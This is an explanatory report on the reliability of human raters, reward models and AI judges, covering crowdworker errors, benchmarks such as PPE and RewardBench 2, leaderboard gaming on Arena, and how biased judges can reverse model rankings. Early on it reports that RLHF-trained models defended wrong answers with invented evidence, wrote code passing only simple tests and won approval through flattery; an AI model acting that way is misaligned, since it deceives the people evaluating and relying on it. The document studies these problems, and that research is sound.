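*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the best-known test of errors that human evaluators share. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source had much less effect, so a text could get facts wrong and still earn a good rating.

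The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either confidently or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the writing was confident. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the texts, perceived confidence correlated with rated quality at 0.68. That figure alone doesn't show that confidence raised the ratings, because better answers might also sound more confident. The error counts are stronger evidence, though they depend on the researchers' labels being correct.

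A control in the same study also suggests that a bad overall impression of a response can lower crowdworkers' ratings of its factuality. When the researchers showed them a response written for a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

A later experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar result. RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed others. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had limited time, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere.

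The evidence on length is more mixed. Wen and colleagues cite work by Kabir and others in which people approved long but flawed answers. Zhang and colleagues note that preference data favours longer responses overall, but they also find that individuals often disagree about the right length. Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, because it may contain more useful information, but it is a mistake when padding makes a reader accept a worse answer. On formatting, Zhang and colleagues' results show differences in taste more than a shared error, since there is often no correct choice between a list and a paragraph.

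Flattery has a similar effect to confidence. Wen and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and others that people approve flawed answers that tell them what they want to hear. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which people favored answers that shared their opinions and were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models were. The order of the responses seems to matter little, since the average preference in HelpSteer3-Preference was within 0.01 of zero on a scale from −3 to 3.

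### Crowdworkers and experts

Experts usually judge more consistently than crowdworkers, but the size of the advantage depends on the question. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared the two groups on 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and the other offered support. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, and crowdworkers were less reliable. Across questions, agreement among experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with agreement between crowdworkers and experts. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the results may not apply exactly to model outputs.

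*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in text labelling. Across the tasks of 14 papers, crowdworkers' agreement with the human coders averaged an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models. HumanAgencyBench reports that its researchers tended to side with a prompted judge over crowdworkers when they inspected cases where the two differed. It suggests that the crowdworkers had too little knowledge or spent too little time.

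But experts can still disagree when a question is vague. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed well on whether a message offered practical advice (κ = 0.77) but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience (κ = 0.29). Studies of mental health found a similar contrast. The two experts in What Users Cannot See reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.69 on how far a response soothed the user or reframed the problem, although the sample was small and the estimates imprecise. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists barely agreed on broader questions of safety and quality. Experts may find it easier to agree on what a response does than on whether it is appropriate.

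Experts are most likely to be worth their higher price when a task requires knowledge that ordinary readers lack. For tone or style, a representative group of users is a better choice, because experts may have different tastes from users.

### Gaming a public vote

On Arena, the public voting site, the companies being ranked can also influence the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of two million comparisons on the site, reports that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

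Every score includes some luck, so a developer who tests several equally good versions of a model and keeps only the highest score will tend to get an inflated one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

The site's operators dispute the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, but a developer who chooses the best of many scores still gains from luck within those margins. The operators' stronger objection is that the gain in the paper's simulations depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. One passage puts it at about 100 points for ten versions, and another at about 50 points for twenty.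 The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means an expected win rate of about 52%, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

LMArena also states that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It planned to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the operators' first replies did not address what he considered the main issue, the unpublished private scores. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models there.

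Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for the advantage of choosing or training a model to please Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. As LMArena points out, a prompted judge decides ArenaHard's results, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have reacted. LMArena sees a benefit in letting developers find the version people like best, while Singh and colleagues see a risk that models will suit the leaderboard without becoming better in general.

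### First impressions or considered judgement?

That dispute is partly about whether an evaluation should measure what people prefer at a glance or what they would endorse after checking.

First impressions matter because users act on them. If someone asks for a poem or a friendlier email, there is little to check, and an evaluator who overrules the user's taste only substitutes their own. But people can learn little from first impressions about qualities that take time to appear. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Wrong medical advice or faulty computer code can cause harm long after the user has approved it.

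Which model wins can depend on whether the evaluation is meant to measure first impressions or considered judgement. In the running example, people prefer model A's response on 55% of prompts. Suppose these are first impressions, and careful checking would reverse a tenth of the choices for A but none of those for B. A's win rate would then fall to 49.5%. Quick votes would be an unbiased measure of first impressions, but would overstate A's considered win rate by 5.5 points. A reward model trained on those votes would learn the same preference for A.

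Considered judgement is harder to define and collect. When Zheng and colleagues showed evaluators the reasoning of a GPT-4 judge they had disagreed with, the evaluators found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, and others may have been swayed by a fluent argument. The second explanation is plausible because Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted wrong answers that came with persuasive arguments. Running a program or looking up a source is a better check than reading another opinion.

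Discussion can also increase agreement. In the 2020 summarisation study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over, but they were colleagues with a common goal, and some may have given way. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave detailed reasons for their ratings, which showed that they disagreed about what a good response was. In such cases there may be no single considered judgement for an evaluation to measure.

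## How well do reward models predict which answer people prefer?

When people vote between two responses, most reward models pick the winner 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many score above 90% on tests where one response is plainly better, but those scores are weak evidence of how well they predict votes when the responses are close in quality or the choice is a matter of taste.

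### Pairs and larger sets

Researchers test a reward model on prompts that each have two or more responses, one of which they have reason to consider the best. The model scores each response without being told which is best. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, and random scores would give 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of sets of N responses in which the reward model scores the best response above all the others. Random scores would get 25% of sets of four right. If a reward model got each of the three comparisons with the best response right with probability p, and its errors were independent, it would get p³ of the sets right, or 34% when p is 0.7. Real errors are not independent, because all three comparisons involve the best response. If that response's score is too low, the reward model may get all three comparisons wrong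 but fail on only one set. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a reward model that got 70% of pairs right and 49% of sets of four.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench from 2024, partly because the format changed. The original used pairs of answers, while RewardBench 2 mostly uses sets of four, in which the best answer must beat three others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists a model that fell from 94.3% to 75.3%. If the comparisons were equally hard, a model that gets 5.7% of pairs wrong would fail at most three times that share of sets, or 17.1%, so the format alone could lower its score to about 83%. At least seven more points must come from harder questions.

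### Who decides which response is better?

Some benchmarks test whether a reward model can predict which answer people choose, while others test whether it can recognise a correct answer, regardless of people's preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests both and keeps the results separate.

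The human half of PPE contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people on responses from 20 models. The accuracy figure excludes ties. The correctness half uses 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single language model, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising which model wrote a response. A program marked each response right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts that the language model nearly always got right or nearly always wrong.

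They assumed that an expert would always prefer the correct answer. Arena's voters are not always experts, so a reward model that got better at spotting errors could match fewer of their votes. Voters also disagree with each other, so no reward model can score 100% on the human half.

RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users. Programs checked whether responses followed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers verified every mathematics answer themselves. For factual accuracy, they used a label only when two language models agreed on it, so a reward model could get credit for sharing those models' mistakes. One area, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit in Ties for scoring every right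 answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones.

It is important to test reward models on new prompts because they may have been trained on the old ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of one leading reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

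### Leading scores

The table shows some results from a comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 30 September 2026). It also includes one reasoning reward model, J1-Llama-70B, from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Evaluator | Type | PPE, human votes | PPE, correct answers | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 70.6% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Reward model | 64.2% | 63.2% | 76.7% |
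| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 52.3% | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning reward model | 66.3% | 72.9% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 67.7% | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 67.3% | 69.2% | 64.7% |
| Random choice | | 50% | 50% | about 25% |

The Skywork model, released in July 2025, led on every benchmark in the comparison, but it may not be the best evaluator available in late 2026. Many of the scores come from Skywork's own report, and both prompted judges date from 2024. Malik and colleagues tested the model themselves and got 78.4% on RewardBench 2, almost the same as Skywork's result. The highest score they list is 84.1%, for a version built on Llama 3.1.

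A single benchmark is not enough to judge a reward model. QRM-Gemma-2-27B matches a much larger model on RewardBench 2 but predicts human votes barely better than guessing. The Skywork researchers found a similar problem when they compared 31 reward models. As scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80% to more than 90%, scores on newer benchmarks rose in some cases and fell or stayed the same in others. Of the 20 models with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the high scores were not 20 independent successes.

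### A check against Arena votes

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with human votes on the same pairs, again without ties. One is a proprietary model that LMArena built from a 32-billion-parameter language model and more than five million human preference pairs. The other is the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which leads the table above. The 95% margins of error below are calculated from the number of pairs.

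| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 |

Outside mathematics, the proprietary model agreed with voters about as often as the running example's reward model, which is right on 74% of prompts. The samples are too small to rank the other three subjects, but the higher score in mathematics is unlikely to be luck. Mathematical answers are often clearly right or wrong, which may make votes on them easier to predict.

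The public model did much worse than its benchmark scores suggest. It matched 70.6% of the votes in PPE but, outside mathematics, only 57% to 66% of the votes here. On coding, the lower end of its margin of error is close to 50%. The prompts and responses differ from PPE's, so the drop could reflect harder comparisons, newer models or training that happened to suit PPE. A published score is a poor guide to accuracy on another set of prompts, and a few hundred human judgements on the developer's own prompts would be more informative.

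The proprietary model had some advantages, since it is four times as large and its training pairs probably included votes from the same site. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because LMArena has not released the model.

### Length and style

Frick and colleagues found that always picking the longer response matched 59.8% of PPE's human votes, a higher share than five of the reward models they tested did. In PPE's coding pairs, the same rule picked the correct program only 31% of the time. A reward model that learns from votes to favour length may therefore also favour longer answers in tasks where they are more often wrong.

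An evaluator's accuracy on pairs in which people chose the shorter response shows how much it depends on length, or on qualities that go with it. Starling-RM-34B's accuracy fell from 62.9% on all pairs to 39.2% on these, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model in the study, fell from 66.6% to 55.8%, and GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, fell from 67.7% to 52.7%. All three are therefore likely to underrate a language model that writes good short answers, although these drops do not prove that any of them rewards length itself.

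Removing a reward model's preference for length does not guarantee that it will predict votes well. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the best evaluator on pairs where the shorter response won, at 62.7%, but it matched only 59.3% of votes overall. If voters favour longer answers, a reward model that gives no weight to length will match fewer of their votes.

### Facts and instructions

Reward models also miss errors of substance. The top-scoring model on RewardBench 2 picked the factually accurate response in 84.6% of sets and the correct mathematical answer in 77.6%. It scored 66.3% on following precise instructions, where many other reward models scored between 35% and 50%. Each of these instruction-following scores has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, because the benchmark has only 160 such prompts. The weakness is still clear, because a simple program can check most of these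 instructions perfectly.

Reward models' accuracy can fall close to chance on hard questions. On PPE's graduate-level science questions, the best reward model picked the correct response in 59% of pairs. On PPE's programming tasks, InternLM2-7B-Reward was right 44% of the time.

A reward model's knowledge comes partly from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data but different starting models. In mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on Llama models ten times as large, because Qwen was already strong in the subject. The preference data mattered more in other areas. One dataset helped with safety and staying on topic, another helped with facts, and combining them gave the best average. Collecting more human comparisons may therefore not be enough to fix a reward model's errors in subjects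 where its starting model is weak.

### Minority preferences

An ordinary reward model must give an answer the same score no matter who asked, unless the prompt reveals what that person wants, because it has no other information about them.

RMGAP tests the easier case, in which the prompt reveals which style of response the user wants. For each of 1,097 questions, Zhou and Li had language models write four responses in different styles. A language model then wrote four prompts, each best answered by a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always favoured the same style would be right on one prompt in four, the same as guessing.

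The best of the 24 evaluators, a prompted judge (Qwen3-235B), was right on 49.27% of the sets. The best reward model that outputs a score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right on 49.16%. Both adapted to the request to some extent. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, so these figures may not carry over to real users.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions from real people with known wishes. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met those wishes and one that avoided them. Evaluators saw no information about the user and had to pick the response that met the wishes. Gemini 3 Flash, a prompted judge, did best, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject. The best scalar reward model reached 75% on questions about society and culture.

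Those scores look high for evaluators that had no information about whose preferences they were predicting. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal wishes partly overlap with what most people want. Differences in general quality may also have raised the scores. The researchers intended the two responses to be equally good apart from personal fit, but human checkers rated the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0.

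A single score also doesn't show how much people disagree. In one dataset with repeated ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart. Their diffusion reward model produces a spread of possible scores instead of one. The scores formed separate groups for 63% of the responses that people rated both high and low, but also for 38% of those on which people largely agreed. The spread was more useful for identifying uncertain predictions. Setting aside the 30% of helpfulness pairs with the least certain predictions raised the model's accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

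### Safety

The top reward model on the safety section of RewardBench 2 chose correctly in 96.7% of sets. This score mostly reflects clear cases, because Malik and colleagues deliberately kept the section conservative in areas where users might disagree about whether a model should help.

Results on RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 real-world scenarios, are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model chose the better response in 80.8% of pairs about helpfulness but only 74.0% of pairs about harmlessness. In sets with several responses, it was right 65.7% of the time for helpfulness and 61.2% for harmlessness. An average over all prompts can hide weaker performance on harmlessness, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use and a few mistakes on them barely change it.

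### Prompted judges and reasoning reward models

Prompted judges and reward models have different strengths. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted judge, chose the right mathematical answer in 89.8% of sets, compared with 77.6% for the leading Skywork reward model. The Skywork model did better on facts (84.6% to 75.5%), safety (96.7% to 88.1%) and choosing responses that stayed on topic (98.4% to 80.5%). A developer who mostly tests mathematics might choose Gemini despite its lower average.

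A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. In PPE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct response in 68% of pairs with one standard prompt and 59% with another. Rewording the user's question can change how an evaluator ranks the responses too. Zhou and Li asked each question in three equivalent ways and counted how often an evaluator ranked all four responses in the same order each time. The best scalar reward model did so for 58% of questions, and Qwen3-235B, which was about as accurate, did so for 16%.

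Writing out their reasoning before the verdict helps reward models most on questions that have a correct answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares models trained on the same pairs with and without written reasoning, and the table gives its results.

| Test | Without reasoning (32B) | With reasoning (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning questions | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
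| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| PandaLM, human preferences | 76.7% | 78.8% |

Reasoning added more than seven points on questions with checkable solutions, but only two on PandaLM, where people labelled the preferences. In a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, it lowered accuracy on safety from 85.5% to 80.7%. The larger model's advantage was greatest when it chose from 32 responses to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions in PPE. It chose a correct response 77% of the time, while GPT-4o and an older Skywork reward model did so 56% of the time. Those two models were trained on different data from the larger model, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

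The cost of written reasoning is harder to justify for judging tone or general helpfulness. J1-Llama-70B, which also reasons in writing, agreed with 66.3% of the human votes in PPE, while the much smaller Skywork model agreed with 70.6% without generating any text.

### Do benchmark scores predict results in training?

Developers often choose a reward model to train a language model with it. Frick and colleagues tested whether benchmarks help with that choice. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to build pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no further scoring. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and a few untrained ones.

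Five of the nine trained models scored higher than the original, and four scored slightly lower. The best gained 38 points on Arena's scale, which means an expected win rate of about 55% against the original. Accuracy on PPE's human pairs predicted these results better than accuracy on its correctness pairs or how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the data. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the results better than its average score, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, although all nine reward models scored well on it, which left little difference between their scores.

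The reported correlation between PPE and the votes is 0.77. With nine models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The study also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best measures probably look better than they would in a new experiment.

In a larger study of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. The link was weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 50% to 69% on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a related result from RMB, where pairwise accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting alignment.

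Some reward models with high scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results in training when developers had built them from a different starting model than the one being trained, or had trained them on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model as it is.

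## Why can an accurate reward model still rank models wrongly?

A reward model can be highly accurate on single pairs of responses and still rank two language models wrongly. The ranking is based on an average over many responses. Errors in favour of one model cancel an equal number in favour of the other, but if most of the errors favour the same model, they bias the comparison towards it.

### The running example in full

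The table applies the running example's rates to 10,000 prompts. People prefer model A's response on 55% of them, and the reward model agrees with people on 85% of those prompts and 60% of the rest.

| | Reward model picks A | Reward model picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 4,675 | 825 | 5,500 |
| People prefer B | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
| Total | 6,475 | 3,525 | 10,000 |

The reward model agrees with people on 4,675 prompts where they prefer A and 2,700 where they prefer B, which is 7,375 of 10,000, or about 74%. But A's win rate is 64.75% under the reward model, compared with 55% under human judgment. The reward model wrongly favors B on 825 prompts and A on 1,800, so A gains a net 975 wins, or 9.75 percentage points.

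Collecting more scores would not reduce this error. Measured by mean squared error, 26 human judgements would be as accurate as even an unlimited number of these scores.

A reward model that agreed with people less often could give a better estimate. Suppose it gave 2,000 of A's wins to B and 2,000 of B's wins to A. It would agree with people only 60% of the time, but the errors would cancel and its estimate would be exactly 55%.

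The errors cancel completely only if the reward model makes the same number in each direction. Equal error rates would still shrink A's lead, though they wouldn't reverse it as long as the reward model is right more than half the time. If it were wrong on 26.25% of the prompts A won and 26.25% of those A lost, its overall agreement would be the same as in the table, but A would lose more wins than it gained because it won more prompts to begin with. A's reported win rate would be about 52.4%.

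In the table, the reward model picks the right winner partly by luck, and it makes A's lead almost three times as large as it should be. With the same error rates, it would put A ahead whenever people preferred A on more than about 22% of prompts. If people preferred B on 70% of prompts, it would still give A a win rate of 53.5%.

### How much bias can a given agreement rate hide?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a general formula for this bias. Let b be a model's true score, such as its win rate according to people. Let p be how often the automatic evaluator agrees with people when the model wins, and q how often it agrees when the model loses. Then

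bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

The first term counts losses that the evaluator wrongly turns into wins, and the second counts wins that it wrongly turns into losses. For model A, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.45 − 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.0975, the same 9.75 points as before. The agreement rate uses the same three quantities:

agreement = pb + q(1 − b).

Agreement therefore fixes the total number of errors but not how they divide between the two terms. If the agreement rate is r, the evaluator is wrong on a share 1 − r of the items. The bias can range from −(1 − r), if every error counts against the model, to 1 − r, if every error favours it. The lower extreme is possible only if the model wins at least 1 − r of the items, and the upper only if it loses at least that share. For example, an evaluator with 74% agreement cannot overrate a model by 26 points if the model wins 90% of the time. At the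 running example's agreement rate, the reward model's estimate could be anything from about 29% to 81% for a model with a true win rate of 55%.

When a developer ranks two models by their separate scores, an evaluator with agreement rate r may overrate one by 1 − r and underrate the other by the same amount. Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). The gap must exceed 30 points at 85% agreement, the rate Zheng and colleagues reported for their GPT-4 judge on MT-bench, and 52 points at 74%. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on every model in the ranking. Few human evaluators agree with each other that often, so no realistic agreement rate is enough by itself to rank these models reliably.

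### Shared and uneven bias

Even a large bias doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every model. Suppose people give model C a win rate of 60% against a baseline and model D a win rate of 55% against the same baseline. A reward model that overrates both by eight points gives them 68% and 63%, so C is still ahead. A reward model that overrates C by two points and D by nine has a smaller average bias, but it gives them 62% and 64%, which wrongly puts D ahead.

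Dorner and colleagues prove that enough automatic scores will rank models correctly if the bias for every model is less than half the smallest gap between true scores. For two models whose true scores are two points apart, a bias of less than one point each is small enough. Developers can reduce the bias to this level by using a few human judgements of each model to correct its automatic scores.

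Length is a likely source of uneven bias, because a reward model that overrates long answers gives the biggest advantage to the model that writes the longest ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that prompted judges' bias towards long answers varies by model family, so a correction tuned for one provider may not work for another.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge can even rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. They assume that each model under test answers correctly wherever the judge does and on some other questions too.

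Take 100 questions, of which the judge gets 80 right. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the first 80 questions, both models match the judge and receive full marks. On the other 20 the judge is wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, a model matches it only by being wrong as well. X is wrong on 15 of them and Y on 5. The judge therefore gives X 95 marks and Y 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. In general,

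judged score = judge's accuracy + 1 − model's accuracy.

Every extra correct answer lowers the judged score. A perfect model would get 80 marks, and an exact copy of the judge would get 100.

Dorner and colleagues support the assumption with earlier research, which found that on real data the more accurate of two classifiers is mostly right wherever the other is right. But the proof does not cover questions with more than two options, because two wrong answers may then differ.

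To see what happens in that case, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question. In the first demonstration, they used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which are correct, as the answer key. They graded Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious models, which they made by correcting more and more of Claude's wrong answers. Each correction raised a model's judged score if GPT-4 was right on that question, but lowered it if GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude. Grading with GPT-4's answers heavily distorted the ranking, even though the true order was known from how the models were made.

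In the second demonstration, which used real models, Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten models that led an MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one but did not completely reverse it.

In both demonstrations, prompted models answered questions with known answers, and neither involved a reward model or human preferences. The formulas for bias and agreement apply to any substitute score, including a reward model's, because they only count errors. Dorner and colleagues note that they even apply to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. The exact reversal is harder to carry over to reward models, because a reward model does not first answer the question and then compare the response with its own answer. It may therefore correctly score a good response that it could not have written.

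The same paper proves a limit on how many human labels such a judge can save when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

### Are the worst cases typical?

One objection is that real errors seldom all skew scores in the same direction, and a simulation in Dorner and colleagues' appendix supports it. Their simulated judge gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, despite being much less accurate than GPT-4 or Llama-3. If a judge's errors are unrelated to the models' errors, a model with 90% accuracy should get a judged score of about 55%, and a model with 80% accuracy about 51%. The gap is smaller, but with enough questions the better model still scores higher. High agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking.

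Measurement can show whether real evaluators behave more like this simulation or more like the worst case. The usual test compares an automatic ranking with a human one using Kendall's tau (τ), which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. A tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

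The best evidence on reward models comes from *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024). It used eight reward models and ten prompted language models to score 63 systems' responses to 500 difficult prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's.

| Evaluator | Type | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted judge | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
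| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 0.82 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.79 |

Reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as much larger prompted judges. At a tau of 0.82, about 9% of pairs were in the wrong order, which is far from the worst case. The table slightly overstates how well the evaluators rank systems, because it gives each one's best result across several ways of combining scores and, for prompted judges, several prompt styles. But some of the disagreement may be due to Arena's voters having judged responses to different prompts than the evaluators did.

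Gera and colleagues also found biases for or against particular systems. Most evaluators overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the automatic evaluators was 38th. Evaluators whose bias varied more from system to system tended to rank systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56), as expected from the theory.

Some evaluators made a different error, exaggerating the lead of strong systems. A system that people preferred about 80% of the time won more than 90% of the automatic comparisons. Yet these evaluators tended to rank systems better than the others did. The gap between an evaluator's win rates and the human ones was a poor guide to how well it ranked systems. A developer who only needs to know which model is better can tolerate this exaggeration, but it would make a reported win rate wrong.

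The evaluators that did best on RewardBench, which measures accuracy on single pairs of responses, were not always the best at ranking systems, although developers may have tuned some of the reward models to that benchmark.

### Close models

A high tau over dozens of models can hide poor performance on the comparisons that matter most, because many of the pairs are easy to rank. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 prompted judges and 18 models in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. The best judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation (which compares positions in two rankings) above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's. But almost all the judges did much worse on pairs of models of similar strength.

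When GPT-4o judged responses to one common set of prompts, its performance fell by about 25 points on pairs of models roughly 40 Arena points apart. If that means a drop of 0.25 in Kendall's tau, GPT-4o ranked about an additional one in eight pairs in the wrong order. A 40-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56%, close to model A's 55% in the running example. Uncertainty in the human ranking is unlikely to explain the drop, since Gao and colleagues left out pairs whose human scores had overlapping margins of error.

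Developers often make such close comparisons when they test successive versions of one model. If the two versions write in much the same way, an evaluator's bias may affect their scores almost equally, which would make the comparison more reliable than these results suggest. This helps less if the new version writes longer answers or uses more formatting.

A model's rank can also depend on which opponent it is compared with. Many evaluations save money by comparing every model with a single fixed one, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared prompted judges' rankings of 22 models with human Arena scores and found that middling anchors gave the best match. One likely reason is that a very strong anchor wins almost every comparison and a very weak one loses almost every comparison, so the results reveal little about how the other models differ.

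### When the judge changes, so does the ranking

Han and Kim (2026), *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five newer prompted judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine models. Unlike Gera and colleagues, they had human votes on the same responses that the judges compared. The median tau was 0.67, with a range from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs of models, the best two judges each ordered 34 as people did, and the worst ordered 21.

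The table shows how many percentage points more or less each judge favoured a provider's models than voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | 0.67 |
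| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | 0.17 |

The two judges with the most accurate rankings had biases of more than ten points. Voters ranked the four Google and OpenAI models at the top and the three Anthropic models at the bottom, so these biases mostly widened existing gaps. Luna's bias instead favored the models that voters liked least. The damage to a ranking therefore depends on whether the bias reinforces or opposes the true order, and a developer cannot tell which without human votes.

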